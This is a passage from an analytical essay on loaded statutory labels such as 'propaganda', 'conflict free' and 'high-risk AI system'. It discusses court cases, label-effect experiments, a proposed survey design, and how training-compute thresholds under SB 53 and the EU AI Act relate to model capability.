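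Justice John Paul Stevens gave the majority's three reasons. First, the act didn't burden speech, because it only made foreign agents disclose more, and Keene could tell his audience whatever he liked about the films. Second, the definition had been law for over forty years, and there was no evidence that misunderstanding had kept a significant number of films from audiences. Third, Stevens argued that courts owe respect to a legislature's power to define its own terms, and must read a law as written, "not as it might be read by a layman".

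Stevens also presumed that people familiar enough with the law to know the term will know that its definition is neutral. This is the least convincing part of the opinion, because a voter who has never heard of the statute can learn from a campaign leaflet that the Justice Department classified a film as propaganda. The historical argument is also weaker than it sounds, since the Court itself noted in a footnote that potential customers had declined to take the film on nuclear war because of its classification.

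Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by two colleagues, wrote that the majority had asked and answered "the wrong question". He argued that the common understanding of the word, backed by the government's authority, deterred Keene, and that the statutory definition did nothing to change that understanding. Blackmun also doubted that Congress had chosen the word neutrally. In 1937, the House committee behind the original act had hoped that "pitiless publicity" would deter "pernicious propaganda".

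Blackmun's best evidence was a letter from the Justice Department to a congressional subcommittee. In August 1983, five months after Keene sued, the department wrote that it would support "a more neutral term like political 'advocacy' or 'information'". Blackmun concluded that even the officials who enforced the law did not need the word.

The majority's result is easier to defend than its statement that "propaganda", as the act used it, "has no pejorative connotation". If people could sue over any unflattering word in a statute, judges would have to edit legislation, and the Justice Department warned that they might then have to edit presidential speeches too. That is a reason for courts not to strike the word, but it doesn't show that the word is neutral.

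### What Congress did with the word

The Justice Department still favoured changing the term after it had won the case. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Justices See No Threat of Censorship to Foreign Ideas*, a spokesman suggested "political advocacy" instead, and Representative Barney Frank was already sponsoring a bill to revise the law.

Eight years later, section 9 of the *Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995* replaced "political propaganda" with "informational materials" and repealed the old definition without adding a new one. Congress overlooked one subsection, and a follow-up bill made the same replacement there.

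This amendment comes close to isolating the effect of a label, because agents still had to put a notice on their materials. But the 1995 act also changed who had to register as a foreign agent, and nobody seems to have repeated the Gallup survey with the new phrase. "Informational materials" isn't neutral either, since it makes a foreign government's advocacy sound more reliable than it may be.

### A phrase that companies had to publish

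The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required companies to investigate the source of any gold, tantalum, tin or tungsten in their products that came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) or its neighbours. Armed groups in the DRC were using these minerals to raise money. The law called a product "DRC conflict free" if it contained no such minerals that directly or indirectly financed or benefited armed groups there. A company that couldn't establish this had to state that the product had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The statement had to appear on the company's website and in a report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets.

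The National Association of Manufacturers objected on free-speech grounds to the phrase, but not to investigating or listing the products. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the association by two votes to one. Judge Raymond Randolph wrote for the majority that minerals don't fight conflicts, so the phrase is a metaphor that assigns moral responsibility for a war. He added that requiring it makes a company tell customers that its products are "ethically tainted", even if the company condemns the war and disagrees that it is to blame.

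The phrase had a factual definition, but the majority held that the definition "cannot save this law". Otherwise, it reasoned, the government could define "fair trade" in factual terms and force companies to announce that their products were not fair trade, even if they strongly disagreed.

The SEC cited *Keene*, but the majority replied that *Keene* was not about compelled speech. The notice on the Canadian films never used the word "propaganda", and Keene did not have to disclose anything. The majority agreed with the manufacturers that *Keene* doesn't allow Congress to make filmmakers call their own films "political propaganda", however the law defines that phrase.

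Judge Sri Srinivasan dissented. He thought the manufacturers would presumably accept a duty to quote the definition when describing the products, and he saw no good reason why a shorthand for it should be unconstitutional. Readers could easily look up the phrase, and a company could add that the law required those words. He compared the rule to ordinary requirements to disclose calorie counts.

Like the government in *Keene*, he treats a phrase and its definition as interchangeable. They are for a lawyer working out who has to file a report, but they may not be for a customer who reads that a phone is not "conflict free", which is presumably why the manufacturers went to court over the phrase.

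The majority also held that a lenient test for compelled factual disclosures applies only to advertising and to product labels at the point of sale, and it found no proof that the rule would reduce the violence. Another court could therefore agree with the result and still reject Randolph's view of definitions.

The full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the case in November 2015, and the government didn't ask the Supreme Court to review it. The ruling still appears to be good law there, though other federal appeals courts don't have to follow it.

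### When the ordinary meaning narrows a definition

*Keene* and the conflict minerals case were about whether the government could use or impose a label. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the label affected what the law covered. After Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist, discovered that her husband had fathered a child with her friend, she repeatedly put toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and door knob. The friend usually noticed them, but once burned her thumb slightly and rinsed it with water.

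Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The act defines a chemical weapon as, roughly, any toxic chemical not intended for a peaceful purpose. A chemical counts as toxic if it can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals.

Read literally, this definition covers what Bond did. The Supreme Court overturned her conviction unanimously, and six of the nine justices did so by reading the definition more narrowly. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that courts may consider the ordinary meaning of a defined term, particularly when it clashes with the definition's reach. Hardly anyone would call Bond's attempts to injure a romantic rival the use of a chemical weapon. Roberts also relied on federalism, since states normally prosecute minor assaults and Congress hadn't clearly said it wanted to take this over.

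Justice Antonin Scalia thought the definition was clear, so the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" was irrelevant. He and two other justices sided with Bond on constitutional grounds instead. His position is close to Stevens's in *Keene*, where the majority said that a statutory definition excludes meanings it doesn't state.

If Congress had banned "morvs" and defined a morv as any toxic chemical not intended for a peaceful purpose, Bond's chemicals would have been morvs. She could still have argued from federalism, but not from ordinary meaning, because "morv" has none. In this case, the alarming term "chemical weapon" made the law milder because its ordinary meaning supported a narrower reading.

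An AI company could try Bond's argument. Suppose that in 2030 it trains a mediocre model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, while the best models use a thousand times as many. It might argue that nobody would call its model "frontier". It would probably lose under SB 53, because a judge has little room to interpret a number and the act has its own procedure for reviewing the threshold. Roberts's worry about federal power also doesn't apply to a state law. The argument suits "high-risk" better, at least where someone has to judge whether a risk is "significant".

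### Whether AI laws make companies use the label

The conflict minerals ruling is most relevant to AI laws that force companies to apply a loaded label to themselves. The frontier acts in California, New York and Illinois don't appear to prescribe a sentence such as "we are a frontier developer", and the EU's AI Act has no set sentence announcing that a system is high-risk. However, some duties in these laws come close to requiring such a statement.

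SB 53 requires developers to publish their transparency reports on their websites, so anyone who knows the act can work out a company's status. A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. It can say that it found very little risk, so this requirement is quite different from having to announce that a product hasn't been found to be conflict free.

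Article 26 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring the label. Organisations that use a system on the Annex III list to make or help make decisions about people must inform those people that they are subject to the use of "the high-risk AI system". Read strictly, this means a bank must tell loan applicants that a high-risk system is assessing them. It could also mean that the bank only has to tell them about the system, without calling it high-risk. Banks will presumably prefer the second reading, and "we use AI to assess your credit" would also tell applicants more than the label would.

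The AI Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. In *Keene*, the majority stressed that the Justice Department did not publicly announce that particular films were propaganda. The Commission's list publicly labels particular models, so an official label is more likely to reach the public in the EU than it was in Keene's case.

The First Amendment doesn't apply in Europe, and the EU's Court of Justice doesn't seem to have ruled on the meaning of "high-risk AI system" or "systemic risk". The high-risk duties don't apply yet, so there has been little to litigate.

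American drafters have more reason to be careful. If a state required lenders to tell applicants, "A high-risk AI system assessed your application," a lender whose program had never wronged anyone could argue, as the manufacturers did, that the law forces it to condemn itself. The lender would have a much weaker objection to "A computer program scored your application," which would still give the applicant the relevant fact.

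Courts have not blocked every disclosure law that AI companies have challenged. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that Elon Musk's company xAI also sued over a California law on disclosing AI training data. A federal district court refused to block that law while the case continues, and xAI has appealed.

### xAI's attack on Colorado's definitions

Colorado's 2024 act, since replaced by one that avoids the term "high-risk", came closer than SB 53 to putting a loaded label on companies' websites. According to xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the act required a developer to publish a statement, on its website or in a public inventory, about how it managed risks of algorithmic discrimination in the types of high-risk systems it developed. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued in April 2026, before the act took effect.

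When xAI argued that the act was unconstitutionally vague, it objected to what "high-risk" covered, not to how the term sounded. The act's test of a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision included any use of AI to generate any content about a consumer that served as a basis for the decision, which xAI said covered virtually all uses of AI. If so, the definition was too broad but not vague. A recruiter who rejected an applicant because of Grok's summary of a CV, for example, could easily tell that the definition applied.

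xAI itself stated that Grok was a high-risk system under the act, because it had to show that the act affected it before it could sue. The same complaint calls xAI "a leading frontier AI developer". The company used "frontier" as praise and accepted "high-risk" only as a legal term.

xAI's challenge to the term "algorithmic discrimination" is much closer to a charge of persuasive definition. The act defined the term to exclude the use of AI to expand a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argued that Colorado was condemning the discrimination it disliked while exempting the kind it favoured. The word "discrimination" does carry strong condemnation, and the exclusion changes what it applies to.

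But the exclusion is narrower than xAI described. An employer that uses AI to find new places to advertise a job enlarges the pool of applicants without rejecting anybody. The legislature also made this policy choice openly, by writing the exclusion into the definition, where opponents could find and attack it, though one can still think it a bad choice. xAI had a better point about vagueness. It asked how far back "historical discrimination" goes and whether it includes the treatment of Irish immigrants in the 19th century, which the definition doesn't specify.

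The court does not appear to have ruled on these arguments. The US Justice Department moved to join the suit on 24 April 2026, Jenner & Block reported. Three days later the court granted a joint motion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The order suspended enforcement and gave xAI 28 days to file again after Colorado adopted rules or a new law, HR Dive reported.

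Colorado adopted its new law on 14 May, with compliance due from January 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026). In early October the suit was continuing, enforcement was still suspended, and the state's attorney general was about to hold a hearing on rules for the new act (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026). The court may therefore never decide whether the old definition of "high-risk" was too vague.

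## Surveys and experiments on what labels do to readers

The justices in *Keene* disagreed about whether a neutral definition changes how people understand a loaded word, and neither side had much evidence. Experiments can test whether readers follow a definition they are given, and whether a loaded label makes them support more duties when the facts stay the same.

### Do readers follow a stated definition?

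Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (2023) ran five studies with 4,365 participants in all for *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People*. They found that lay readers respond both to the setting (a law or some other text) and to the type of term (ordinary or legal). Participants regularly took terms in laws to have technical meanings and deferred to legal experts about what those meanings were.

This partly helps defenders of statutory labels. Someone who reads "high-risk AI system" in an act may well suspect that it has a special meaning, but they still won't know what that meaning is, and someone who reads it in a headline has less reason to suspect one. Deference could even make the label more misleading, because a reader who assumes that experts chose the words may also assume that experts examined the system.

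In *Reading Law with Linguistics*, Waldon, Condoravdi and colleagues report an experiment on American gun law that gave readers the definition. They asked people whether a law's definition of "firearm" included gun parts kits, which are sets of unassembled parts. Everyone was told that most people could assemble a kit in an hour or two with the right tools. Some participants saw a narrow definition, which covered weapons that work now. Others saw a fuller one that also covered weapons designed to work or easy to convert. Further groups judged kits for bicycles and tables under matching definitions, and half of all participants read a company rule instead of a law. Each person answered one question, and 988 people passed the attention checks.

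With the narrow definition, 65 percent said that "firearm" included the kits, compared with 73 percent with the fuller one. Across all three nouns, the fuller definition raised the odds of a "yes" by about two-thirds, so the wording of a definition does affect how readers respond. Whether the definition came from a law or a company rule made no detectable difference.

But the noun mattered too. The odds of a "yes" were about half as high for bicycles as for firearms, although the definitions had the same structure. If readers had applied only the definitions, the nouns should have made little difference. Tables scored about the same as firearms, so the alarming sound of "firearm" probably doesn't explain the gap. The study also had no group without a definition, so we can't tell how many people would have called a kit a firearm anyway.

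Older research on jurors is less encouraging. Smith (1993), in *When Prior Knowledge and Law Collide*, studied people whose own ideas of particular crimes conflicted with the legal definitions. In two experiments, the first with 85 psychology students who listened to recordings, people used their own idea of a crime even when nobody told them its name. In a third, explicitly telling people to disregard what they already believed didn't help.

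These results suggest that changing the label may not solve the problem. If "morv" replaced "high-risk AI system," readers would still have the same associations with the facts described. A program that ranks job applicants may worry people whatever the law calls it. If so, the label does less harm than its critics fear, so replacing it with a neutral term would also help less.

The available alternatives can also affect how people use a legal term. Mott and Solomon asked lay people to act as mock jurors and describe someone who had harmed another person. Participants were less likely to say that the person acted "knowingly" when they could choose "recklessly" instead, whether or not they had received legal definitions of the two words. Similarly, someone who knows that the EU prohibits a worse class of systems might find the label "high-risk" milder than someone who sees it alone.

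Malle and Nelson (2003) argue that when people already have a concept and must learn a slightly different legal one, the old concept interferes with the new. On this view, "high-risk" should cause more trouble than "frontier model", since everyone has an idea of high risk but few people outside the field have a settled idea of a frontier model. A term with no everyday meaning, such as "Roth IRA", should cause the least. But *Polysemy and the Law* (2023) argues that words with both a legal and an everyday sense can make communication more efficient, though they can also confuse lay people and mislead legal decision-makers.

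*Conceptual control* draws on psycholinguistics to argue that people don't fully control the stereotypes a familiar word brings to mind, even when they are deliberately reasoning with a new sense of the word. That would explain how someone can recite a definition correctly but still draw the wrong conclusion from the label.

Most of these experiments test people within minutes, while the definition is fresh. Landes and Reuter used a more demanding method. They tried to change people's concepts of "planet" and "dinosaur" to match the experts', then tested them later without revealing the connection. They succeeded with "planet" but not with "dinosaur", which suggests that a new definition can last but that drafters can't rely on it. A delayed test is more realistic for AI labels, because most people who see "high-risk AI system" in the news will have read the definition long before, if ever.

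### Does the label change support for duties?

The best-known test of a loaded legal label used a label for people rather than AI systems. Harris and Socia (2014), in *What's in a Name?*, surveyed 1,000 American adults through the polling company YouGov. Half of them, chosen at random, rated statements about "sex offenders" and "juvenile sex offenders". The other half rated the same statements about "people who have committed crimes of a sexual nature" and "minor youth" who had done so. The table combines respondents who agreed strongly with those who agreed somewhat.

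| Statement | Agreed, "sex offender" wording | Agreed, neutral wording | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish all their identities on the internet | 76.3% | 71.9% | Yes |
| Restrict them from living near schools and playgrounds | 85.8% | 81.1% | Yes |
| Ban them from social networks | 62.4% | 53.8% | Yes |
| Ban them from the internet | 40.6% | 33.1% | No |
| They can learn to lead an offence-free life | 30.3% | 30.1% | No |
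| Put juveniles on the public registry | 53.6% | 42.4% | Yes |
| Juveniles are at high risk of becoming adult offenders | 68.9% | 60.5% | Yes |

The significance tests used the whole five-point scale, not just the share who agreed. On that scale, the effects were small. The largest, on registering juveniles, was about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the one on publishing identities was about a seventh.

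The label often strengthened people's opinions more than it changed which side they took. Strong agreement with publishing identities rose from 43.3 to 53.3 percent, but total agreement rose by only about four percentage points. A yes-or-no question would have missed much of this effect.

The last row is the most interesting for AI law because it concerns a belief about danger. Respondents who read "juvenile sex offenders" were more likely to think that such youths would offend as adults, although the survey gave neither group any information about reoffending. The label seems to have led readers to a factual belief that supports a policy, which is how Macagno and Walton think loaded words work.

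The two wordings may not have described the same facts. "Sex offender" may make people think of someone convicted of a serious assault, while "people who have committed crimes of a sexual nature" could include someone guilty of indecent exposure. If so, the two groups of respondents were partly judging different people, and a reader could reasonably want stricter rules for one than for the other. "Minor youth" may also sound younger than "juvenile". Harris and Socia mention grammar as another possible explanation, since a noun such as "offender" may suggest a fixed trait in a way that a verb does not. The neutral statements about juveniles also still contained "sex offender", in the name of the registry and in the phrase "adult sex offenders", so the comparison didn't fully isolate the effect of the label.

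Other studies of this label disagree. An abstract reposted in NARSOL's *New study examines the effect of labels* describes an experiment in which 310 people were less willing to volunteer with groups such as "sex offenders" and "murderers" than with the same groups described neutrally. People who had read the labels were also more likely to use them in their own answers, which suggests that a label in a law could spread. But in *Changing Language May Not Be Enough to Change Public Perceptions*, Robles, Cheema and colleagues gave participants one of eight versions of a public announcement. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, neutral wording did not remove negative views.

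The results may differ because a survey statement about "sex offenders" gives readers almost nothing except the label, while an announcement can give them other reasons for concern. This is a guess, but it fits Smith's finding that people use what they already believe about a crime even when it isn't named.

### "Algorithm" or "artificial intelligence"

The closest evidence from AI comes from Langer and colleagues' *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), which reports two experiments on terms for automated decision-making systems. In the first, 397 people, most of them British, each saw one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "robot" or "decision support system", and rated the thing it named. The choice of term had a large effect on some ratings, accounting for 44 percent of the variation in how familiar the thing seemed, 18 percent in how competent it seemed and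 14 percent in how controllable it seemed.

The same people then judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks, including predicting the weather and diagnosing mental illness. The term had no significant effect on these judgments. The researchers suggest this may be because comparing the system with a human leads people to treat every term as simply "not a human".

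In the second experiment, 622 participants read a short story about an employee called Chris. In one version, the system assigned Chris a machine part to check. In the other, it judged his performance from recordings of his calls. Participants gave better ratings for fairness and trust when the system was called an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than when it was called "artificial intelligence", although the story was otherwise identical. A longer questionnaire on procedural justice showed no effect from the choice of term.

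The task affected fairness ratings much more than the term did. On a seven-point scale, average ratings ranged from 3.00 to 4.05 across terms for judging Chris's performance, and from 5.56 to 5.91 for assigning him work. If this holds for AI laws, people's views about hiring software will depend mostly on its use in hiring and less on its legal label.

Langer and colleagues also suggest, but didn't test, that a label matters less when people know more about the system, for example that it was right in 95 percent of test cases. This matters for statutes because a legal definition also gives readers information about the system, though most readers learn much less from "more than 10^26 operations" than they would from an accuracy rate.

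The experiment doesn't settle whether a label can carry a hidden value judgment. "Robot" and "statistical model" suggest different kinds of technology, so readers may have inferred how the system worked instead of responding to praise or blame in the word. The researchers also didn't ask about support for regulation.

### An experiment on "high-risk AI system"

None of these experiments tested "frontier model" or "high-risk AI system". A suitable test would compare both a loaded label with a neutral one and a definition with no definition. The Gallup survey in *Keene* made neither comparison.

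Suppose all participants read about a program that a bank uses to assess loan applicants. They learn what data it uses and how often it makes mistakes. A computer then assigns each person at random to one of four groups:

| | Definition withheld | Definition shown |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded label | "The law calls this a high-risk AI system." | The same sentence, plus the definition |
| Neutral label | "The law calls this a listed-use AI system." | The same sentence, plus the definition |

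The definition would explain that the law gives this name to AI systems with certain listed uses, including credit assessment, without requiring anyone to measure an individual system's danger first. "Regulated-use system" might suit a statute but would be a poor choice here, because the word "regulated" could itself encourage people to support regulation.

Participants would then rate how strongly they support particular duties, such as keeping technical documentation, and how likely the program is to do serious harm. A third question should ask whether they think someone tested the program and found it dangerous, because this question has a correct answer and most directly measures whether the label implies such a finding.

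The sample has to be large. Suppose 50 percent of people support the duties with the neutral label and 55 percent with the loaded one. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (80 percent power). The standard formula turns these into the multipliers 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560.

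Four groups of this size would total 6,240 people. With about 500 per group, as in Harris and Socia's survey, a comparison of percentages would reliably detect only differences of about nine points or more. Their 7.5-point gap on banning people from the internet was not statistically significant, but with groups that small, this is weak evidence that the label had no effect on that question.

Showing that a definition *removes* a label's effect takes even more people, because it means comparing two differences, each with its own error. If support were 55 percent with the loaded label and no definition, and 50 percent in the other three groups, the study would need about 3,130 people in each of the four groups, or some 12,500 in all. At the rate Waldon and colleagues paid, a dollar for about four minutes, the participants would cost roughly $12,500 before fees, which is little compared with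 the cost of complying with a badly labelled law.

### Which results would count for or against the charge

The groups that saw the definition matter most, because a reader who sees only "high-risk AI system" can reasonably assume that someone assessed the risk. A higher danger rating among readers who saw only the label might just reflect trust in official language, though it would still mean that the label misleads people who see it in a headline.

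If the loaded label raises both danger ratings and support for duties among people who have read the definition, that supports the charge of persuasive definition. The facts and the legal meaning are the same under both labels, so only the label can explain a difference. The charge also requires that the law changes what "high-risk" ordinarily covers, and the experiment can't test that.

If the label had an effect only when the definition was missing, stating the definition would cancel the warning, as defenders of stipulation say it should, and the remedy would be to print the definition wherever the label appears. If the label had no effect in either case, the charge would fail for these readers and this label, though the study could miss a small effect. With 1,560 people per group, the margin of error on a difference is about 3.5 points, so a measured difference of zero would rule out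 an effect of five points but not one of two.

A label may also change danger ratings without changing support for more duties, or the reverse. If people think the program is more dangerous but don't want more duties, the label misleads them without changing their views on policy. If they want more duties without thinking the program is more dangerous, that fits Stevenson's account, in which a word transfers an attitude directly, better than Macagno and Walton's account of a missing premise.

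It would be worth asking the same people again a few weeks later, as Landes and Reuter did, without mentioning the first survey, because participants who ignored the label on the first day might later remember "high-risk" and forget the list.

A separate version of the experiment should test "frontier model" against "high-compute model" as the neutral label. Critics disagree about whether "frontier" makes a model sound glamorous or alarming, so researchers should ask participants how capable and how dangerous the model seems, and whether they would want to use it. If the word impresses some readers and frightens others, average support for duties could stay the same even though the label affected nearly everyone.

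### From lay readers to judges and legislators

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2025), survey experiments in the field often examine the intuitions of lay people. They are the right people to ask about public support, but their answers are a doubtful guide to how compliance lawyers read legal definitions.

Many American judges say they give a statute the meaning it would have for an ordinary reader, so evidence about ordinary readers helps show whether they do. On this basis, Tobia, Slocum and Nourse's *Statutory Interpretation From the Outside* (2022) used 4,500 people and a sample of law students to test the rules of thumb that courts use to read statutes. In the dispute over gun parts kits, the Supreme Court decided in March 2025 that the law could cover some kits, as most of the survey's participants had. But this is one case, and the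 majority opinion cited a brief by the researchers, so the agreement isn't independent evidence that judges read as lay people do.

Judges may also deliberately return to a label's ordinary meaning. Bryan Garner, who writes on legal language, describes a 2012 Connecticut case in which the court held that a "hand-held" scanner must be one that a person can hold, although the statutory definition didn't say so. Garner approves because he thinks courts should presume that drafters haven't departed from a word's general meaning. A lay reader who returned to the ordinary meaning of "high-risk" after reading its definition might have forgotten the definition. Both would give the same result in a survey, but the judge has a reason and must usually give it in writing.

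Legislators are the hardest group to study because there are so few of them. Even if all 120 of California's took part, with 60 seeing each label, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 26 percentage points or more, far larger than any in Harris and Socia's survey. Researchers could recruit legislators from all fifty states, or committee staff, who write the analyses that members read. A label can influence a legislator's vote without misleading them. They may know exactly what "high-risk AI system" means and still hesitate to tell voters that a high-risk system should have fewer rules.

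## What compute thresholds actually capture

Readers who take "frontier model" to mean one of the most advanced models in existence will often be wrong unless training compute closely tracks capability. SB 53 depends on the same relationship, because the amount of compute used to train a model is a reason to demand reports from a company only if it indicates what the model can do.

### Counting the operations

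The usual estimate for a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, happen while the model makes its prediction, and about four more go into working out how to correct the parameter. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

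A model with 4 × 10^11 parameters that learns from 4 × 10^13 tokens therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations,

which is below SB 53's threshold of 10^26. With 5 percent more tokens the total is 1.008 × 10^26, and the same design is a frontier model. The two versions would probably be almost impossible to tell apart in use.

SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the smaller version can add only another 4 × 10^24 operations before it reaches the threshold. Suppose its developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes practice answers and learns from the better ones. If it writes 1.4 × 10^12 tokens and learns from all of them, the learning adds 3.4 × 10^24 operations and the total stays just below the threshold. But writing the answers takes about two operations per parameter per token, or another 1.1 × 10^24, which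 takes the total just over. The act counts the computing used for reinforcement learning, which can't happen without practice answers, so it seems better to include the operations used to write them.

A developer can do most of this arithmetic before training starts, which is an advantage of compute over capability. When the California Department of Technology reviews the definition, it has to consider how early a company can find out whether it is covered and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute is hard for outsiders to verify because developers mostly keep their figures secret, so everyone else has to estimate them.

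### How many models are above each threshold

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, searched recent releases, benchmark leaderboards and popular downloads for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold. Where developers had published the number of parameters and training tokens, it calculated the compute from them. Otherwise it used the hardware and training time, and if those were also unavailable, it inferred compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested the benchmark method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2.

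The resulting list ends in mid-2025 and has 33 models from twelve developers, including Aramco, the Saudi oil company. Epoch couldn't rule out another 22 models. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected, since many had already spent over $10 million on a training run.

Only two models on the list have estimates above California's threshold. One is Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26. The other is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, but Epoch marks that figure as speculative and thinks the true value could be as low as 5 × 10^25.

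Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, written after the act passed, states instead that no current model meets the threshold, which it puts "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. This is almost certainly wrong. Epoch estimated Grok 3's training compute from the training time, the available hardware and xAI's statements, and that estimate would have to be more than four times too high for Grok 3 to fall below the threshold. Epoch estimates that even GPT-4, released in 2023, used about a fifth of the threshold, so the gap was less than one order of magnitude two years before the act passed.

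In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* forecast how quickly the number of models above each threshold would grow. It starts with the size of the largest training run each year, which depends on hardware spending, computing power per dollar and how long the run lasts. Epoch then assumed that the training compute of other models would be spread out below the largest much as it had been since 2010, and drew random samples to estimate how many would exceed each threshold. The table shows its three scenarios.

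| Scenario | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | Models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute, 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | about 80 | 528 |

These counts include only "notable" models, such as those that are highly cited or achieve record results. Epoch also counts a base model and its later versions as one, so a regulator who counted each version separately would get a higher number. A separate extrapolation for released models in general gives 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Under both forecasts, a threshold meant to cover a handful of models will soon cover dozens.

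There doesn't seem to be a full public count more recent than Epoch AI's. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) writes that only "a handful" of models are believed to be above 10^26, but the memo cites Epoch's work from 2025. The largest training run Epoch knows of is still that of Grok 4, which was released in July 2025 and used about 5 × 10^26. Epoch finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 by July 2026. Either the largest runs are no longer growing that fast or developers have stopped talking about them.

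Some new evidence favours the first explanation for at least one company. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, some of them much less, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). These include models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that he later clarified that the figure includes training after the main run, so it is close to what SB 53 counts.

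If one of the leading developers adds so few models to the total, Epoch's median estimate of 30 models by the start of 2027 looks too high, and the conservative figure of 10 looks more plausible. But Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, who may be well above the threshold.

### Better models from the same compute

Compute is a decent guide to capability when models differ widely in compute but use similar training methods, and a much worse one when the methods differ. Epoch calls it a useful proxy because models with more compute generally do better on benchmarks.

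In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, compared capability with pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better. The table shows his figures, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), beside Epoch's estimates of compute. AECI is an index of general capability. Losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

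| Model | Estimated training compute | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | Nearly the same as 3.7 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Nearly the same as 3.5 | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | No estimate | 0.902 | 149 |

Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 in the same month, and the Claude model scored slightly higher with about half the estimated compute. This comparison is only suggestive, because Epoch's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranges from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26. The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o are even less useful here. Epoch inferred them from benchmark scores by assuming that compute tracks capability, so they can't be used to test whether it does.

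The comparison between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.5 doesn't have this problem. GPT-4.5 was clearly better at predicting text, yet o3 scored 12 points higher. Most of the difference presumably comes from reinforcement learning and the extra computation o3 uses when it answers. SB 53 counts the operations used for reinforcement learning, but that count doesn't measure how well the developer used them.

This kind of progress is not limited to a few models. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares downloadable reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well. Their capability still rose about half as fast as that of the best downloadable models. Ivanov warns that the result may not hold for the leading companies' private models.

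Better training methods can also move a given level of capability below the threshold. If a model takes 3 × 10^26 operations today and new methods make training three times as efficient, an equally capable successor will need only 10^26. SB 53 covers models trained with *more than* 10^26, so the successor would not be a frontier model. Researchers use the term "effective compute" for a count adjusted for such gains, but the adjustment requires measuring how efficient each developer's methods are, so the count is no longer simple.

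Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies use a lot of compute on experiments to find better training methods before they commit to a long run. SB 53 counts the operations that go into a particular model, so these experiments probably don't count. A company could use 5 × 10^26 operations on research and 8 × 10^25 on the final model and stay below the threshold, while a less careful rival that used 2 × 10^26 on an inferior model would be above it. Transformer suggests that something like this happened with Grok 4, which used more pretraining data than any earlier model but wasn't judged much better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

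### Distillation and long answers

Distillation separates compute from capability in a different way, because the smaller model learns from the output of a larger one that somebody has already trained. Suppose the larger model is the one with 4 × 10^11 parameters and 1.008 × 10^26 operations. It writes 10^13 tokens of text, and a new model with 5 × 10^10 parameters learns from them:

- Training the small model takes 6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^24 operations.
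- Writing the text takes 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24 operations.

Even if the compute used to write the training text counts, the small model's total of 1.1 × 10^25 is about a ninth of California's threshold. Counting it matters more in the EU, where the small model is just above the threshold with that compute included and well below it otherwise. The small model may come close to the large one at the tasks the text covers, though it won't match it at everything. Only a rule based on where a model's training text came from, like the clause New York dropped, would reliably cover such models.

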